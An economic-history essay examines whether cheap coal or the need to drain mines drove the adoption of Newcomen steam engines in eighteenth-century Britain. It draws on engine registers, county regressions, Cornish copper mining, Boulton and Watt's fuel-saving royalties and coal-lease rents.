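By Liddell's account, coal at Farnacres sold for about 2s. 11d. a ton on average. At the first price in the table, the engine would have saved only £18 a year over horses if he could have sold every ton it burned, and £71 if it burned free slack. Counting the engine's wear over twenty years lowers the break-even coal price to 1s. 2d. a ton, less than half his average price. In a shallow pit, under the patent, slack could decide whether an engine was worth having. This fits Allen's view that the great inventions of the period barely covered their costs at first, even in Britain. He quotes Desaguliers, who wrote in 1744 that colliery engines ran on "the Refuse of the Coals, which would not otherwise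 be sold".

Greater depth made the price of slack less important. Raising the same water from 250 feet takes 5.25 horsepower, about what the 1712 engine could deliver, so Liddell might have managed with one engine and the same capital charge. Without it, he would have needed 22 or 23 horses instead of 13 or 14. The engine would have paid with coal at up to 8s. 3d. a ton, more than large coal cost at Griff pithead. This assumes that the licence stayed at £150, although at Park the Proprietors charged more for extra depth. A still deeper or wetter pit needed a larger engine, but the cost probably rose more slowly than the power. As Nuvolari explains, doubling an engine's power meant widening the cylinder by only about 40 per cent, while doubling the power from horses meant keeping twice as many.

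Longer running hours favoured the Newcomen engine over horses, because the owner paid the same interest and licence however long it ran, while pumping through the night required extra relays of animals. But they weakened the case for a Newcomen engine over Watt's, because Watt's design saved more coal the longer it ran, while the difference in purchase price stayed the same. If von Tunzelmann's pumping engine had run for half the hours he assumed, the break-even coal price for a new one would have doubled, from 5s. 10d. to 11s. 8d. A colliery that pumped day and night therefore had a strong reason to give up horses in 1720 and, unless its coal was very cheap, a stronger reason than most to consider a Watt engine by 1780.

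The end of the patent in 1733 made more difference at a pit like Farnacres than the price of slack. Liddell could have saved at most about £53 a year by burning slack that nobody wanted, because that is what the engine's coal would have cost at 2s. 11d. a ton. A similar owner after 1733 saved £150 by not paying for a licence. Without that payment, an engine would have been cheaper than horses with coal at up to 12s. 1d. a ton, or 9s. 4d. if the owner allowed for wear. Both prices are well above what large coal had cost at Griff pithead, so an owner who no longer paid the Proprietors could afford to burn coal he would otherwise have sold.

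## Where the engines were built

If cheap fuel was the main reason for buying an engine, engines in every trade should have been concentrated where coal was cheap. If flooding was the main reason, they should have gone to wet mines of all kinds. The coalfields had both cheap coal and wet mines, so the many engines there fit either explanation. A nationwide count does more to distinguish the two. It shows that counties with cheap coal built more Newcomen engines, even allowing for how much coal they mined, but the best evidence for this comes from after 1775, when the engine was more than sixty years old.

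### The register of engines

In 1967 the historian John Harris suggested that builders might have built 1,330 steam engines in Britain by 1800, and thought that even this figure could be too low. Kanefsky's *Steam Engine Building in the Eighteenth Century* describes how John Robey, who wrote and published books on mining, responded by starting a card index of individual engines. Kanefsky, then writing a doctoral thesis at Exeter on the spread of power technology, took over the index, added engines from his own reading, and put the details on punch cards so that a computer could sort and cross-check them. The two men published their results in 1980, with a list of 2,191 engines. Kanefsky has kept correcting the list, and the latest version has more than 2,500 entries, plus over 200 engines whose existence is uncertain.

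An entry can give the year an engine started work and its place, county, owner, type, maker, industry, job, power and cylinder size. Many entries have gaps. In 38 per cent of them the date is only the year somebody first mentioned the engine, and Kanefsky warns that an early colliery engine could have been running for many years by then.

Overcounting happens mainly because owners moved engines, so the same machine can be counted at each site. Kanefsky now leaves out engines he knows were second-hand, since counting every move would badly distort the figures for some counties, especially Cornwall. He still expects that some of the engines he lists as new were second-hand.

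The register's main omission is small engines. From the late 1780s many foundries made them for textile mills and other factories, but few of these foundries left detailed records. The register therefore probably overstates the collieries' share of engines at the end of the century. It understates their share at the beginning when engines were first reported long after they were built. For example, a colliery engine built in 1725 but first documented in 1740 would be missing from the early count.

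The register also records only the first erection of each engine, as Kanefsky (2024) points out in *Explanation of the Database*, and notes a move or a scrapping only where he happens to know of one. It therefore can't show how many engines were working in a given year, which could differ greatly from the number built. Nuvolari and colleagues, who used a version with 2,279 engines, count 75 Newcomen engines built in Cornwall over the century. A timeline of Cornish mining by CISMAS, a maritime archaeology group, lists only one of them as still working in 1783.

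### Engines by period and industry

The next table gives the number of engines in each period. It includes the few Savery engines with Newcomen's.

| Period | Newcomen engines | Newcomen engines per year | Watt engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1733 | 97 | 4 (from 1710) | none |
| 1734–1774 | 442 | 11 | none |
| 1775–1800 | 616 | 24 | 479 |

These figures account for 1,634 of the 2,279 engines. The rest were presumably of other designs or of no recorded type. The number of Watt engines may be slightly too high, since Jennifer Tann, who worked through the papers of Boulton and Watt's firm, put it at 449.

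Building nearly trebled after the patent expired in 1733, from four engines a year to eleven. Nuvolari and colleagues see this as some support for the view that the Proprietors' charges had slowed the engine's spread. The true increase was probably smaller, because some engines counted in the second period must have been built earlier and gone unmentioned until then. More people could also build an engine by then. The work required unusual skill in the early years, and the Proprietors' agents and licensees trained much of the first generation of builders.

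Newcomen engines spread first in the coalfields of Staffordshire and Warwickshire, and by 1733 the north-east and Cornwall had some too. Stonier Parrott and George Sparrow, the partners at Griff, put up more than fifteen of the first hundred or so. The historian M. W. Flinn noticed that Staffordshire and Warwickshire had a far larger share of the engines than of the country's coal, and he attributed this to the partners being based there. After 1733 Shropshire ironmasters began using engines in dry weather to help the waterwheels that blew their furnaces, and after 1775 textile manufacturers in Lancashire and Yorkshire took them up.

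The 22 engines dated 1750 in Kanefsky's online register show roughly how engines were divided between industries in the middle of the century. Fifteen (68 per cent) were at collieries: six in the north-east, four around Bristol, three in South Wales and two in Yorkshire. Two of the north-eastern engines were at Ravensworth, where the Liddells' water-powered coal mill stopped at about that time. Five more engines were at tin, copper and lead mines, one supplied water to part of London, and one was at a private house in Cornwall. Since 22 is twice the yearly average for the period, some of the dates are probably rounded.

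Counting engines doesn't show how much power each industry had. In the 1750 entries, colliery engines had cylinders 26 to 66 inches across, so the largest piston had more than six times the area of the smallest. The three engines at Cornish mines had cylinders of 52 to 54 inches, and their pistons had on average about a third more area than those at collieries. For this reason Kitsikopoulos used the latest version of the register to estimate each industry's horsepower by 1800, rather than its number of engines. His finding that Newcomen engines came to dominate colliery drainage is also separate from the collieries' share of engines, because steam could have done most of the pumping at collieries even if most engines had been elsewhere.

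### Was the first engine at a tin mine?

Newcomen may have built his first engine at a mine that had no coal of its own. Nuvolari and colleagues think it highly likely that he built one in 1710 at Wheal Vor, a tin mine in the Cornish parish of Breage, two years before the engine near Dudley.

The evidence for this is late and contradictory. In a paper read in 1824, more than a century afterwards, Joseph Carne mentioned an early engine at Wheal Vor but was unsure whether it was Savery's or Newcomen's. Twenty years later, in *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine*, William Pole thought it was probably Newcomen's, because Savery had a share in Newcomen's better engine and would hardly have promoted his own inferior one. But Pole believed that it started work "a little before 1714", after Newcomen had built an engine in the Midlands.

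Modern historians also disagree about the date. In the dates CISMAS has collected, Rolt and Allen place the engine between 1710 and 1714. John Rowe has the mine closing in 1715 after an apparently unsuccessful attempt to use a Savery or Newcomen engine, while R. J. Stewart suggests that an engine went up in 1716 and worked for about four years. The mine is uncertain too. Cornwall Council's *Theme 3b Engineers and inventors* (2014) mentions the Great Work mine as another possibility, and Grace's Guide repeats a tradition that also names Balcoath, in the parish of Wendron. Cornish Mining's *Engines and Steam Technologies* claims only that Wheal Vor had the first engine at any metal mine, which could be true even if it dated from 1713. The 1712 engine is still the earliest well-documented one, so "highly likely" seems too strong for a Cornish engine in 1710.

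If the story is true, the first person to try a Newcomen engine had to bring in coal by sea, so cheap fuel was not necessary for a first trial. The story would matter much less for explaining how the engine spread. CISMAS reports only five recorded engines in Cornwall by 1727, and Pole cites the Cornish writer William Pryce, who put the number at just one in about 1740. An early trial that few other mines copied would fit the idea that expensive coal held the engine back, although a first attempt at a new machine can fail for many other reasons.

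### How quickly each county took up the engine

Nuvolari and colleagues compared counties by fitting an S-shaped curve to the running total of engines in each county that had at least ten. A curve of this kind climbs slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. Its simplest form is:

N = K ÷ (1 + e^(−a(t − b)))

N is the number of engines built by year t, and K is the ceiling at which the curve levels off. The curve reaches half its ceiling in year b, and a sets how steeply it climbs. The researchers also tried a more flexible curve, whose steepest part need not come halfway up, and for each county they kept whichever curve fitted better. They measured speed by how many years a county took to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling. With the simple curve this is 4.39 divided by a. For Durham a is 0.059, which gives about 75 years.

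| County | Newcomen engines built by 1800 | Ceiling of the curve | Years from 10 to 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanark | 26 | 37 | 36 |
| Glamorgan | 13 | 13 | 38 |
| Lancashire | 85 | 644 | 38 |
| Cornwall | 75 | 75 | 42 |
| West Riding of Yorkshire | 100 | 261 | 44 |
| Northumberland | 163 | 169 | 70 |
| Stafford | 59 | 61 | 72 |
| Durham | 103 | 112 | 75 |
| Derby | 62 | 98 | 81 |
| Warwick | 39 | 46 | 130 |

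Cornwall's curve rose faster than those of Northumberland, Durham, Staffordshire, Derbyshire and Warwickshire, all of which had coal. This doesn't necessarily contradict the cheap-fuel explanation, because the curve compares each county only with its own ceiling, the total number of Newcomen engines it would ever build. Cornwall was much closer to its ceiling than Northumberland, but over the main part of the climb it gained about 1.4 engines a year, compared with 1.9 in Northumberland and 1.2 in Durham.

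Cornwall's curve was also short because its mines stopped buying Newcomen engines early. According to CISMAS, one of the last Newcomen engines in the county went up at the Dolcoath mine in 1775, and Cornish mines started ordering Watt engines the next year. Northumberland built about half of its Newcomen engines after 1773. Cornish owners had the stronger reason to stop buying Newcomen engines, which burned so much coal, so the shape of Cornwall's curve is consistent with fuel prices mattering a great deal.

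Some of the curves are mostly guesswork about what would have happened after 1800. Lancashire had 85 Newcomen engines by then, but its curve levels off at 644. Cumberland had 23, and its curve levels off at 564, reaching half that number in 1878. Nuvolari and colleagues say that such curves only describe what happened. They quote the economist Giovanni Dosi, who compared such curves to the curve of a cholera epidemic, which can't explain why some people fall ill and others don't.

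The average time from 10 to 90 per cent was 18 years for Watt's engine, against 68 for Newcomen's, though the data on Watt's engine cover only about 25 years. Neighbouring counties tended to have similar numbers of Newcomen engines in all three periods, but for Watt engines the pattern was too weak to distinguish from chance. One possible reason is that Watt's engine needed less coal, so it could work farther from a coalfield. Another is that local millwrights built most Newcomen engines, while Boulton and Watt set out to sell to the whole country.

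### Coal prices and engines after 1775

Nuvolari and colleagues then looked directly at the effect of coal prices for the years 1775 to 1800. They used negative binomial regression, a statistical method for counts that vary a great deal, because many counties had no Newcomen engines built in those years and one had 72. The method estimates how the expected number of engines changes with one factor while the others stay the same. Besides the price of coal, the factors were the county's population, coal output, waterwheels, blast furnaces, cotton mills, wool mills, its residents' steam-engine patents and, in some versions, whether it was one of the fast-growing industrial counties.

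They had coal prices for only 41 counties, ranging from 6s. 4d. to 46s. 8d. a ton. To include all 84 counties, they also ran the analysis classing each county's coal only as cheap or expensive. They give the dividing line as about 14s. in one part of the paper and 16s. in another, and class 51 counties as having expensive coal.

| Difference between otherwise similar counties | Newcomen engines | Watt engines |
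|---|---|---|
| Coal 1s. a ton dearer | 0.7 fewer | no significant effect |
| Dear coal instead of cheap | 6.2 fewer | 3.6 fewer |
| One more steam patent | 0.4 more | no consistent effect |
| One more blast furnace | no significant effect | 0.35 more |

An effect is significant if chance alone would be unlikely to produce it. The average county built 7.3 Newcomen engines and 6.4 Watt engines in these years. A coal price one shilling higher was associated with about a tenth fewer Newcomen engines. Each further shilling reduces the predicted number by the same percentage, so the reduction gets smaller as the number of engines falls. If coal cost ten shillings more, the model predicts about 70 per cent fewer Newcomen engines.

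The results for Watt engines seem to conflict, because the price of coal in shillings made no clear difference but being a county with expensive coal did. This is probably because the two analyses cover different places. The 41 counties with known prices include London and Cornwall, where coal was expensive and which bought 77 and 56 Watt engines respectively. Many of the other 43 were places like Rutland, Radnor and Caithness, which had expensive coal but little industry that needed an engine. The regression controls for population and some industries, but it includes no figures for breweries, waterworks or canals, all of which used a lot of steam power.

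The comparison between counties with cheap and expensive coal is also weak evidence that coal prices mattered more for Newcomen's engine than for Watt's. In the version of the model that fits the data better, a county with expensive coal had 14 per cent as many Newcomen engines as a similar county with cheap coal, and 26 per cent as many Watt engines. In a second version, which makes a different assumption about how widely the numbers vary, the two figures are nearly the same, at 11 and 14 per cent. The price in shillings is better evidence, because in both versions it has a clear effect on Newcomen engines and no significant effect on Watt engines.

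None of this directly concerns the first buyers. Owners had already put up 539 engines by the end of 1774. A cotton spinner in 1790 could choose between Watt's engine and Newcomen's, which by then needed no licence, while a coalowner in 1715 was choosing between a licensed Newcomen engine, horses and giving up the pit. The price of coal may have mattered more or less to the coalowner than to the spinner, and we can't tell which from the later figures.

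### Cheap coal or wet coal mines

Coal was cheap in the counties that had coal mines, so its price could simply reflect how many mines there were to drain. The regression therefore controls for each county's coal output. Among the 41 counties with known coal prices, an extra million tons mined per year was associated with nearly twice as many Newcomen engines. The price of coal still made a difference after this adjustment, which is the best statistical evidence that cheap fuel mattered in its own right.

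But coal output is only a rough guide to how much pumping a county needed. Two counties could mine the same amount, one from shallow, dry seams and the other from deep, wet ones. If the counties with the cheapest coal also had the deepest mines, some of the apparent effect of price would be due to their greater need for pumping. Output also depends partly on the engines, since a colliery that could drain a deeper seam could raise more coal.

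Counties that mined a lot of coal but paid a high price for it would make a useful comparison, but there were few of them. Gloucestershire and Somerset come closest. Nuvolari and colleagues class both as dear-coal counties, although they had collieries around Bristol, four of which appear in the register's entries for 1750. The owners of those collieries could burn coal at the pithead price instead of the county price. The county price is therefore a reasonable measure of fuel costs for a mill or a brewery but a poor one for a colliery, where the cheap-fuel explanation is supposed to apply.

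A better test would be to rerun the regression without the colliery engines, which is possible because the register gives an industry for most engines. If places with expensive coal still had fewer Newcomen engines, the need to drain coal mines could not be the reason.

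## Engines where coal was dear

Cornish tin and copper mines needed pumps as badly as any colliery, but their coal came by sea from South Wales and was expensive. London's water companies also needed to pump water, and coal was expensive there too. Both places got Newcomen engines, though Cornwall had very few until Parliament made coal cheaper there.

### Cornwall and the coal duty

At the start of the eighteenth century the government taxed all coal carried by sea. In *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine*, William Pole put the duty on one engine's coal at nearly £350 a year, almost as much as Newcomen charged for the engine at Griff in 1714. Pole also quotes the economist J. R. McCulloch, who put the duty at half the price paid to the coal owner. If both figures hold for the same engine, its coal cost about £700 a year in Wales, and the duty raised this to £1,050 before shipping.

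The investors in Cornish mines, known as adventurers, petitioned Parliament to refund the duty on coal burned in engines. Their petition, which Pole prints in full, probably dates from before 1730. They called engines "the only method we know of by which the old mines can be worked" and argued that the refund would cost the Treasury nothing, since no mine was burning coal in an engine. Cornwall had five recorded engines by 1727, so either the owners had stopped them all or the petitioners were exaggerating.

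Parliament granted the refund in 1741. The owner paid the duty, then swore before a customs officer that he had burned the coal in an engine draining a tin or copper mine, and got his money back. According to the Act, the duty had made engines "impracticable" in Cornwall. But Pole noticed that whoever drafted the Act had evidently worked from the petition, so the Act isn't independent evidence of this.

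William Pryce knew of only one engine in the county in about 1740. He reported, in figures that Pole repeats, that owners put up more than sixty in the thirty-six years after the refund, and rebuilt or enlarged over half of these as the mines got deeper. William Borlase, who published a natural history of the county in 1758, mentioned a very large one at Herland, with a 70-inch cylinder. He thought an engine could handle the water in nearly any mine, and that the only objections were the expense of building it and its "vast consumption of coals". When Smeaton toured Cornwall in 1770, he made notes on eighteen large engines, eight of them with cylinders between 60 and 70 inches across.

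Pole credited the refund with all this, and the timing partly supports him. The Proprietors' patent expired in 1733. If their charges had been the main obstacle, engines should have started arriving then, but by Pryce's count there was still only one seven years later. Even on the figures above, the refund was worth less than a third of the fuel bill. If a saving that small brought in dozens of engines, an engine must already have been close to paying at many mines.

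But copper mining was growing at the same time. Cornish Mining WHS's *Theme 3a Technology and infrastructure* puts the output of copper ore at 6,000 tons a year in the 1720s, about twice that two decades later, and nearly 30,000 tons by 1770. Owners with more ore to reach had more reason to buy an engine, whatever they paid for coal. They also needed somebody to build the engines. Nuvolari notes that Joseph Hornblower, one of the men who brought the engine to Cornwall, had first built several in the Midlands. The county was therefore drawing on skills that engineers had learned largely at collieries.

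### How copper paid for the coal

Even without the duty, a large engine in Cornwall burned about £3,000 worth of coal a year, according to an estimate by Pryce that Pole cites. A mine could pay this only if its ore was valuable enough. Thomas Williams, who ran a rival copper mine on the Welsh island of Anglesey, told Matthew Boulton in 1781 that the Cornish could not afford to work their mines if copper fell below £80 a ton. At that price, a mine would have had to raise more than about 38 tons of copper a year to pay for the coal, because the smelters also took a share.

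Owners reduced pumping where they could. In 1748 Sir William Lemon began a drainage tunnel to the Poldice mine, and miners later extended it to dozens of other mines as the Great County Adit. Engines in these mines then had to lift water only as far as the tunnel.

*Power & Profit* (O'Sullivan, 2021) uses the papers of Boulton and Watt to show that whether an engine was worth running also depended on the price of copper. Copper's prospects looked excellent in the late 1770s. The East India Company had been buying more of it, and in 1779 the Navy decided to cover the hulls of its whole fleet with it. Cornish mines ordered a cluster of Watt engines to reach deeper ore. In 1780 the government restricted exports of sheet copper, and the Company's purchases collapsed. In the early 1780s the price fell to about £70 a ton. By March 1782 some of the most successful mines had stopped their engines,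 and by April Cornish mines were no longer ordering new ones. Later that year the Navy suspended its sheathing programme after several copper-bottomed ships sank.

Trade recovered and then collapsed again. In October 1787 four hundred miners marched on Truro because the owners had stopped the engines and put the miners out of work. The engines were as efficient as before, but the copper no longer sold for enough to pay for the coal. Williams said he could sell his copper at £50 a ton without a loss. His mines on Anglesey were open pits and did not depend on steam engines.

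A mine owner could afford a wasteful engine if its fuel cost very little, as slack did at a colliery, or if the water covered something valuable. In Cornwall, the value of the copper could therefore partly make up for the high price of coal. At the pithead, coal was worth only a few shillings a ton, so few collieries could have paid Cornish prices for fuel.

### London's water companies

London burned coal shipped down the coast from Newcastle. Allen finds that in the early eighteenth century a given amount of heat cost far more in London than in Newcastle, and he attributes the difference to shipping costs. Unlike a copper mine, a London water company sold only water, which it piped to houses.

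In the 1720s the York Buildings Company, whose works were beside the Thames near the Strand, began using a Newcomen engine to pump water to its customers. It gave the engine up after a few years, and the usual explanation is the cost of coal. But the company was also in difficulty because of land it had bought in Scotland, so it might have stopped using the engine even if coal had been cheaper.

Other engines ran at London waterworks later. The Hopkin Thomas Project reproduces an old estimate that in 1775 there were ten engines at work at London waterworks, thirty in Cornwall, seventy at collieries and twenty elsewhere. On these figures, nearly a third of all engines were in places that got their coal by sea. That share is probably too high, because the estimate includes only ten engines in total for all collieries outside the Newcastle district. This is hard to believe, since Staffordshire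 and Warwickshire had been building engines for sixty years by then.

London buyers took to Watt's engine much faster than to Newcomen's. Nuvolari's county figures show 44 Newcomen engines in Middlesex, which then included much of London, over the whole eighteenth century, and 77 Watt engines in its last twenty-five years. Breweries and other new users of steam bought some of the Watt engines, so they weren't all replacements. Still, London had plenty of uses for an engine, and buyers there bought few until one was available that burned much less coal.

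### Early engines abroad

Builders took the Newcomen engine to the Continent within a few years of its first success. One was running near Liège, in what is now Belgium, by the early 1720s, and another at Fresnes in northern France from 1732. Both were at coal mines, so they show that mine owners outside Britain might want an engine too, but not how much cheap coal mattered compared with the need to pump.

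The engine at Dannemora in Sweden is a better test, because it drained iron mines in a country whose main fuel was wood. Marten Triewald, a Swede who had helped to build engines in the north-east of England, put it up between 1726 and 1730. *Technology on Trial* (Lindqvist, 1984) describes the steam engine in Sweden as both a solution and a threat, because it promised power to industry but would use up scarce fuel. Swedish ironworks needed the same forests for charcoal, so burning wood under a boiler left less for making iron. The engine became the subject of a lawsuit in 1731 and was rejected in 1736, and the mine went back to horses.

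Fuel may not have been the main reason the Dannemora engine failed. Hardly anybody in Sweden knew how to run or repair it. Kitsikopoulos finds that even in Britain, not many more than a dozen engineers were building engines between 1706 and 1775. An engine that broke down often could have failed at Dannemora even if wood had been free.

### Why Britain?

Historians disagree about why the engine was invented in Britain. Allen gives an economic explanation. The science behind the engine came from Italy, Germany and France, where experimenters had shown that air has weight and that condensing steam leaves a vacuum. Turning this science into a working machine took years of expensive trial and error, and Allen argues that this was worthwhile only in Britain, where many people could use the result. Britain had the largest mining industry in Europe, mostly because of its coal, and the coal mines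 could fuel the engine cheaply.

His main evidence is a comparison of energy prices in six cities in the early 1700s. Energy was cheapest in Newcastle and most expensive in Beijing. Paris was close to Beijing, and London and Amsterdam were in between. But only Newcastle is on a coalfield. A Newcomen engine at a colliery near Liège would also have burned coal at the pithead price. The most important comparison is therefore between British and continental coalfields, which the six cities don't provide.

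In *Innovation and Technological Diffusion*, Kitsikopoulos (2016) starts from the need for pumps. He argues that mines in Germany and around Liège already had machinery that solved their drainage problem. German miners, for example, used long lines of wooden rods to carry the motion of a waterwheel to a shaft some distance away. Britain was relatively backward in mining, failed to copy this machinery, and so had to find something else. He also gives some credit to Henry VIII's break with Rome, which passed monastery land to private owners who were keener to drain its mines. His argument can explain why Liège, which had coal of its own, did not produce the engine first.

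This explanation also has difficulties. One of the mines around Liège was among the first on the Continent to buy an engine, which is odd if those mines had already solved their drainage problem. British owners knew about water power too, having built coal mills in the north-east for a century, and on the Derwent they had run short of water. Rods could have carried power farther from a wheel, but they could not have increased the flow of water that drove it.

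The two explanations partly answer different questions. Kitsikopoulos explains why British mine owners were still looking for a better pump in 1700, and Allen explains why such a wasteful pump was worth buying once it existed. Evidence from Cornwall supports Allen's account of the engine's spread within Britain. Mine owners there had the same need and no better pump, but they bought very few engines until coal became cheaper. The invention is harder to explain because it happened only once. Newcomen lived in Devon, nearer to the tin mines than to any large coalfield, and cheap slack may have mattered less to him than to his customers.

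### A royalty on saved fuel

Dear coal was a nuisance for people selling Newcomen engines, but for Boulton and Watt it was a source of income. Cornish adventurers had inspected Watt's first successful large engine and reported well of the fuel it saved, and Cornish mines were soon ordering their own. The partners did not make their money by manufacturing engines. Each year they took a third of the value of the coal an engine saved:

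royalty = ⅓ × (coal a Newcomen engine would have burned − coal actually burned) × price of coal

O'Sullivan reproduces their estimate for the Chacewater mine in 1777. The new engine would raise 100 gallons per stroke from a depth of 104 yards, at twelve strokes a minute. It would burn 2.5 weys of coal a day (a wey was a coal-trade measure), while the two Newcomen engines needed for the same work would burn 6.5. With coal at just over £2 11s. a wey, the saving of 4 weys a day, or 62 per cent, would be worth £10 6s. a day, or £3,090 in a year of 300 working days.

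The next table applies the same saving to cheaper coal. The second and third rows are illustrations.

| Coal | Yearly saving | Boulton and Watt's third | Left for the mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chacewater, 1777 | £3,090 | £1,030 | £2,060 |
| Example: a quarter of the Chacewater price | £773 | £258 | £515 |
| Example: a twentieth of the Chacewater price | £155 | £52 | £103 |
| Slack that nobody would buy | nothing | nothing | nothing |

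The mine's share of the fuel savings also had to cover the higher price of a Watt engine. A colliery with more slack than it could sell would have saved no money by burning less of it, so the partners would have earned no royalty there, and the owner would have lost money on the engine even if they had waived it.

Watt made the same sort of calculation about other customers. In 1782 he estimated that an engine for one mill would bring in no more than £20 a year, which would "do little more than pay the trouble". Boulton had reminded him in 1777 that "there is but one County of Cornwall". The county provided most of the firm's profits in its early decades, and its royalties peaked at £9,241 in 1786.

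The adventurers complained about the royalty almost from the start, and O'Sullivan thinks they had a better case than historians usually allow. At Poldice, Boulton and Watt's tables assumed that Newcomen engines would have burned between three and four times as much coal as the mine's newest Watt engine. A royalty of a third of that supposed saving equalled 80 to 100 per cent of what the mine actually spent on coal for the engine in 1785 and 1786. But Poldice could never have afforded so much coal and would have closed without Watt's engine, so the partners were charging for a saving on fuel that nobody would have bought. In practice they often settled for less. Their tables put the royalties on Poldice's three engines at about £168 a month in the middle of 1785, but for the first five months of that year the mine had paid £125 a month under a fixed agreement.

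The royalty also reduced the reward for careful firing. Because the partners measured the coal an engine actually burned, a mine that saved another pound's worth of coal had to give them 6s. 8d. of it, while a mine that paid a fixed sum, like Poldice, kept the whole pound.

### Collieries that kept the old engine

Nuvolari counts the engines built in each county over the century. The counts for the two main coal counties of the north-east suggest that colliery owners had little interest in Watt's design.

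| County | Newcomen engines | Watt engines | First Watt engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northumberland | 163 | 20 | 1778 |
| Durham | 103 | 18 | 1791 |
| Cornwall | 75 | 56 | 1777 |

About half of Northumberland's Newcomen engines were built after 1773, so owners there put up roughly four new Newcomen engines for every Watt engine they bought. Nuvolari thinks the low price of coal there probably gave Newcomen's engine an advantage. Owners may also have preferred it because a local millwright could build it and they paid no royalty on it.

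These figures show what owners bought but not how long they kept it. Von Tunzelmann's break-even coal price for replacing a working engine, 11s. 3d. a ton, was well above the pithead price at most collieries, so we would expect them to run their old engines until they wore out. The Newcomen engine at Elsecar in South Yorkshire, for example, pumped water from the local colliery from 1795 until 1923, when electric pumps replaced it. It is famous because it survived, so we can't infer from it how long an ordinary engine lasted. But its owners installed it twenty years after Watt's engine came on the market and kept using it for more than a century after his patent expired in 1800.

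### The Cornish engine reports

Cornish owners kept looking for savings after they stopped paying Boulton and Watt. In 1798, during a lawsuit over the patent, the scientist Davies Gilbert and a mine captain named Jenkin had recorded the duty of every engine in the county. They found an average of about 17 million foot-pounds per bushel of coal, according to Grace's Guide. At 94 pounds to the bushel, that is 11 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour.

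In 1811 a group of mine owners agreed to have Joel Lean, a respected mine captain, inspect their engines regularly and publish the results. The first three reports appeared in a local newspaper. From 1812 *Lean's Engine Reporter* was a separate monthly publication, which his family continued after he died that year. For each engine it listed the load on the piston, the coal burned, the number and length of the strokes, and the duty, which was the work done per bushel of coal. It also described how the engine was built and run. Owners could compare their engines with their neighbours', and a top place on the list was excellent advertising for an engineer.

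Nuvolari treats this as a case of collective invention, in which competitors share what they learn about a machine instead of patenting it or keeping it secret. Sharing made sense in Cornwall because the mines earned their money from metal, not engines. A mine investor who helped his neighbour burn less coal lost very little and could expect to learn something in return.

The best engines passed 40 million in the 1810s and 80 million by the late 1820s. At 94 pounds to the bushel, their coal consumption fell below 5 pounds per horsepower-hour and then below 2½. Allen gives a slightly higher figure, 3 pounds, for 1847. The rise from 17 million is partly due to a difference in what was measured, because the 1798 survey gave the average for the whole county, while the later figures are for the best engines only.

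Much of the improvement came from high-pressure steam. The engineers Richard Trevithick and Arthur Woolf let steam into the cylinder at high pressure and shut the valve early in the stroke. The steam kept expanding and pushed the piston the rest of the way, so the engine got more work out of the same amount of steam.

Some engineers elsewhere did not believe the figures. G. H. Palmer argued in 1838 that no steam engine could exceed 44 million, because the accepted theory of heat did not allow it. That year the East London Waterworks bought a second-hand Cornish engine for £7,600, on condition that it average 90 million over twelve months, with a penalty if it fell short. The seller must have been confident that the Cornish figures were roughly right to accept those terms.

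### Did cheap coal discourage saving it?

Manufacturers in Lancashire, where coal was cheap, mostly kept to Watt's low-pressure engine until the late 1840s, more than thirty years after the first Cornish reports. In France, where coal was expensive, factories were using about 300 of Woolf's engines by 1824. We would expect this if people save fuel mainly when it is expensive. Engineers who wanted Lancashire manufacturers to switch blamed prejudice and fear of high-pressure steam, and they may have been partly right. But the newer engines also cost more to buy for the same power, and manufacturers with cheap coal lost less by waiting.

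The price of coal did not fully determine where engines improved. Smeaton built his standard engine of 1772 at a colliery, where coal was cheap. In Cornwall, where coal was expensive, the engineers' work on their boilers had achieved little, and the first better engines came from Smeaton and Watt, neither of whom was Cornish.

Cheap fuel therefore seems to explain when mines adopted the engine better than why they wanted it. Collieries were using Newcomen engines in large numbers a generation before Cornish mines were, but the Cornish mines bought them too once the duty on coal was gone and they had enough copper to pay for the fuel. They might not have been able to without the collieries, whose orders had given builders thirty years of practice. Because their fuel was cheap, collieries later had little reason to pay for improvements that saved coal. Watt earned his royalties mainly from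 copper mines, and the owners who paid for monthly reports on their engines were those who had to buy all their coal.

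## Whether engines made coal cheaper

Coal-burning engines at mines probably did little to lower the price of their own fuel in the eighteenth century. If pumping had made coal much cheaper to mine, engines would have cost less to run, more owners would have bought them, and coal would have become cheaper still. Engines let owners work particular pits that horses could not keep dry, but this did not necessarily make coal cheaper overall. Coal at the pithead did not get noticeably cheaper, and London prices later fell mainly because of cheaper carriage and lower taxes.

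### Two explanations for a steady price

*Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869* (Clark and Jacks, 2007) concludes that coal output grew mainly because demand rose, and much less because mining techniques improved. The study starts in 1700, before the Dudley engine. An earlier draft, which sets out the method step by step, starts only in 1740, when collieries had been using engines for nearly thirty years.

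According to the draft, yearly output in the north-east grew twelvefold between the 1740s and the 1860s, while the price of coal near the pithead rose only moderately after allowing for inflation. One explanation is that the north-east had plenty of coal that cost about the same to mine, so miners in 1740 could have dug far more if demand had been higher. The other is that the easy coal was running out, which would have raised costs sharply, but better pumps and other improvements roughly offset the increase. Both explanations fit the same prices and output, so Clark and Jacks turned to the rents that mining companies paid to landowners.

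### What the rents suggest

A landowner with an easily worked seam could lease it now or leave the coal in the ground and lease it later. Waiting paid if

expected rent per ton next year > rent per ton this year × (1 + interest rate)

Suppose coal sells for 5s. a ton at the pithead and costs 4s. 6d. to mine, leaving 6d. for the landowner. If he leases the seam now and invests the sixpence at 4.5 per cent, he will have 2s. 11d. after forty years. He would do better to leave the coal in the ground only if he expected it to sell for more than 7s. 5d. by then. An owner who accepts a low rent today therefore probably does not expect coal to become much more expensive.

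Clark and Jacks calculated what rents would have been if owners had expected mining costs to rise four- or fivefold in forty years. Easy seams would have earned 3s. 6d. a ton in rent in the 1740s, about 42 per cent of the price at Newcastle. In more than 200 actual leases from the north-east, rents averaged about 10 per cent of the pithead price. The highest were below 30 per cent, and actual rents in the 1740s were about a tenth of the calculated figure.

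Some owners even took money to keep their coal in the ground. The Grand Allies, an alliance of coalowners, paid £300 a year from 1734 to 1776 to keep St Anthony's colliery, near the Tyne, out of production. If its owner had expected coal to become much more expensive, he would have had good reason to wait without being paid.

The low rents are good evidence that fear of an imminent coal shortage was not widespread. They are weaker evidence about the engine's effect, because what an owner could charge for shallow coal depended on how easily his rivals could reach deep coal. By 1740 rivals could use a Newcomen engine without a licence to reach it, so the engine may have kept rents low. Some owners, such as Sir Richard Newdigate, who had debts at Griff, also needed money too urgently to wait.

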